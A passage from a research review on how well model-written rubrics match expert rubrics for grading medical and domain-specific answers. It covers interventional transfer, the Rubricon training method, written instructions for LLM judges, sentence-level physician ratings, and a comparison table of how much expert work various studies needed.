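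In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that the average match between model-written and expert rubrics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5 (1 is perfect), depending on how they defined similarity. Even the expert rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60% of the time.

They propose a different test, which they call interventional transfer. The model that wrote an answer edits it as little as possible, so that it meets every criterion in one rubric or fails every one. A judge then scores the edited answer on the other rubric. If the two rubrics measure the same things, both scores should change together. For edits that improve an answer, the measure is:

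gain = (criteria met after the edit − criteria met before) / criteria not met before

For edits that make it worse:

loss = (criteria met before the edit − criteria met after) / criteria met before

Suppose an answer meets 6 of 10 expert criteria. An edit that satisfies every model-written criterion raises the count to 7, a gain of 1 out of a possible 4, or 25%. An edit that fails every model-written criterion lowers the count to 2, a loss of 4 out of a possible 6, or 67%.

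The researchers tested this on 105 HealthBench questions with answers from GPT-5.6 Terra. Three models wrote rubrics from the questions alone.

| Edit to the answer | Scored on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all model-written criteria | Expert rubric | Gain of 11% with Opus 5's rubrics, about 5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and none with Qwen3.8-27B's |
| Meet all expert criteria | Model-written rubric | Gain clearly above zero only with Qwen's rubrics |
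| Fail all model-written criteria | Expert rubric | Loss of 55–70% |
| Fail all expert criteria | Model-written rubric | Loss of 40–65% |

The gain of about 5% with DeepSeek's rubrics could be due to chance. The older checks had made all three models' rubrics look mediocre and roughly equal, and did not reveal this difference between gains and losses.

Length explains part of the difference. The edits meant to fail a whole rubric cut answers to between 42% and 62% of their original length, and an answer that has lost half its text will do badly on almost any rubric. But the pattern remained when the edits changed one criterion at a time, which shortened answers by only 8% on average. Editing an answer to meet a model-written criterion it had failed improved at least one expert criterion in 13% to 18% of cases, while editing it to fail one it had met made at least one expert criterion worse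 in 43% to 53%.

A likely explanation is that model-written and expert rubrics both include the obvious requirements, which a strong model's answer already meets. The requirements it misses are less obvious, and the two rubrics differ more on those. A similarity check supports this. On a scale from 0 to 9, model-written criteria that the answer met averaged about 4.5 in similarity to the closest expert criterion, and those it failed averaged about 3.5.

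This suggests that model-written rubrics are more useful for detecting that a good model has become worse than for improving it. A hospital could use one to detect that an update has made its assistant's answers much less complete, but couldn't rely on it to detect a single outdated kidney threshold, because the model that wrote the rubric may not have included a criterion for it. The pattern didn't appear in answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

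Tkachenko and colleagues got a better result by training a model rather than editing answers. Their method, Rubricon, has a model write five rubrics for a question and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on such rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench questions. On 500 other questions, the trained model's score by the physicians' criteria showed a relative increase of 20.5% over its score before training.

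Both results can be right. A model with 9 billion parameters probably still misses many obvious requirements, so it has more to learn from a rubric that mostly lists them. Rubricon also had the physicians' example answers, which the three models in the editing study did not. The researchers didn't train another student on expert criteria, so we don't know how much those criteria would have added.

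Rubricon removes a criterion if the stronger model's answers meet it noticeably less often than the weaker model's. This is a weakness for catching shared errors, because if the stronger model has learned an outdated rule and the weaker one hasn't, this step could delete the criterion that would have exposed the mistake. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics, which takes much less time than writing them from scratch.

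### Written instructions for judges

Experts can also write general instructions once, instead of criteria for every question. Clinicians did this for a teacher model when they revised MeditronFO's prompts, but there was no comparison to show the effect. Two other studies tested instructions for judges.

*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues) had judges compare model-written sentences about oil and gas drilling with reference sentences. In one example, the reference describes work with a 12¼-inch tool between 6,213 and 6,401 feet, while the model's sentence gives 12½ inches and 6,250 to 6,350 feet. The two sentences look almost the same to someone outside the field.

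*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compared judges given only a short prompt with judges given eight criteria. The criteria were weighted using experts' judgements, with half the weight on whether the main operation was the same. With large judges, of about 70 billion parameters or more, the experts' criteria brought scores much closer to human ones than the short prompt did. Small judges did worse with the criteria than with the short prompt, because they applied the criteria wrongly and the weights carried these mistakes into the score. The paper recommends having a program add up the points, since the judge may get the arithmetic wrong. It also warns that even with larger judges, reliability still depends heavily on the prompt and scoring method.

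*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time, with detailed written instructions for both. The table shows how well they agreed with one another. For single sentences, the first figure uses a three-point scale, and the second combines the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer.

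| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.27 |

These figures cannot be compared with Cohen's kappa, because this version of kappa assumes that raters who guess choose every category equally often. This assumption gives high values when nearly all answers are correct.

Rating single sentences helped the physicians agree on facts, but it made relevance harder to judge, because relevance depends on the whole answer. It also can't show that a warning is missing, since there is no sentence to rate. For example, every sentence in an answer about metformin may be correct even if the answer never mentions kidney function.

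Rating each sentence instead of the whole answer also changed the results. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' short replies scored 0.78 for correctness, while the two models' longer replies scored 0.92 and 0.93. The physicians' replies scored 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence, so the raters judging whole answers had apparently mistaken brevity for inaccuracy.

The judge model GPT-4o received the same two sets of instructions, but the more detailed, sentence-level set did not consistently increase its agreement with the physicians. On the three-point scale, agreement rose for correctness and risks but fell for relevance. With yes-or-no verdicts, it fell for all three. The study didn't test a judge without detailed instructions, so it can't show whether such instructions are better than none. Its results don't contradict the drilling study, which compared experts' criteria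 with a short prompt.

### Expert work and its results

The table compares these uses of expert time with three projects from earlier sections.

| Expert input | Work needed | What it fixed | What it left | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking disputed labels (Ye and colleagues) | 57 items | Showed which of two models' labels were better | Errors that both models made | Good for the labels; no student trained on physicians' corrections |
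| Physicians' criteria as training rewards (Gunjal and colleagues) | Criteria for about 3,500 questions; hours not reported | Student scored 10.9 points higher than with a judge that had no criteria | No advantage over model-written criteria based on reference answers | Moderate; one small student, and the same judge for training and testing |
| Reference answers that a model turns into criteria (Gunjal and colleagues) | One answer per question; hours not reported | Student scored 3.9 points higher than with model-written criteria alone | Mistakes in the reference answers | Moderate, for the same reasons |
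| Human criteria for judges (Zhang and colleagues) | 2–10 criteria per request, from two annotators and a reviewer | Judges were right 22–28 points more often | At least 15% of verdicts still wrong | Good for difficult general requests; no specialist fields |
| Criteria for professional tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 10–20 hours per task | Experts agreed closely on verdicts | Some vague criteria, and judges' mistakes in applying them | Good for agreement; no training test |
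| Weighted criteria for drilling reports (Benzine and colleagues) | Not reported | Large judges came closer to experts | Small judges did worse | Limited; one narrow task |
| Rating single sentences (Bologna and colleagues) | Almost 8 minutes per answer, compared with 4 for a whole answer | Better agreement on correctness | Missing warnings, and relevance | Moderate; six physicians |
| Revising the teacher's prompts (MeditronFO) | Four clinicians; hours not reported | Assumptions about US hospitals, and unsuitable sources | Possibly outdated rules | Weak; no comparison |
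| Reviewing every item (SafeMed-R1) | 160 physicians over two months | Discarded or corrected about 28% of candidates | Errors that hurried reviewers missed | Weak; no comparison |
| Guidelines for annotators (VRSBench) | 1,004 hours of annotators' time; experts' hours not reported | Visible errors in image descriptions | An unmeasured number of errors | Weak; no comparison |

Only two of these studies varied the amount of human input. Zhang and colleagues gave judges between two and eight human criteria, and the first two brought most of the benefit. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences per answer had a correlation above 0.8 with ratings based on six. Rating only three cuts the time to about what it takes to rate a whole answer.

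Both results concern grading. None of the training experiments compared students trained on data with different amounts of expert work, such as 50, 500 or 5,000 corrected answers. Developers can calculate how many expert labels they need to measure an error rate, but they have no comparable estimate for training data. Ye and colleagues' setup could provide one if physicians corrected increasing shares of the disputed training labels and a new student were trained on each version.
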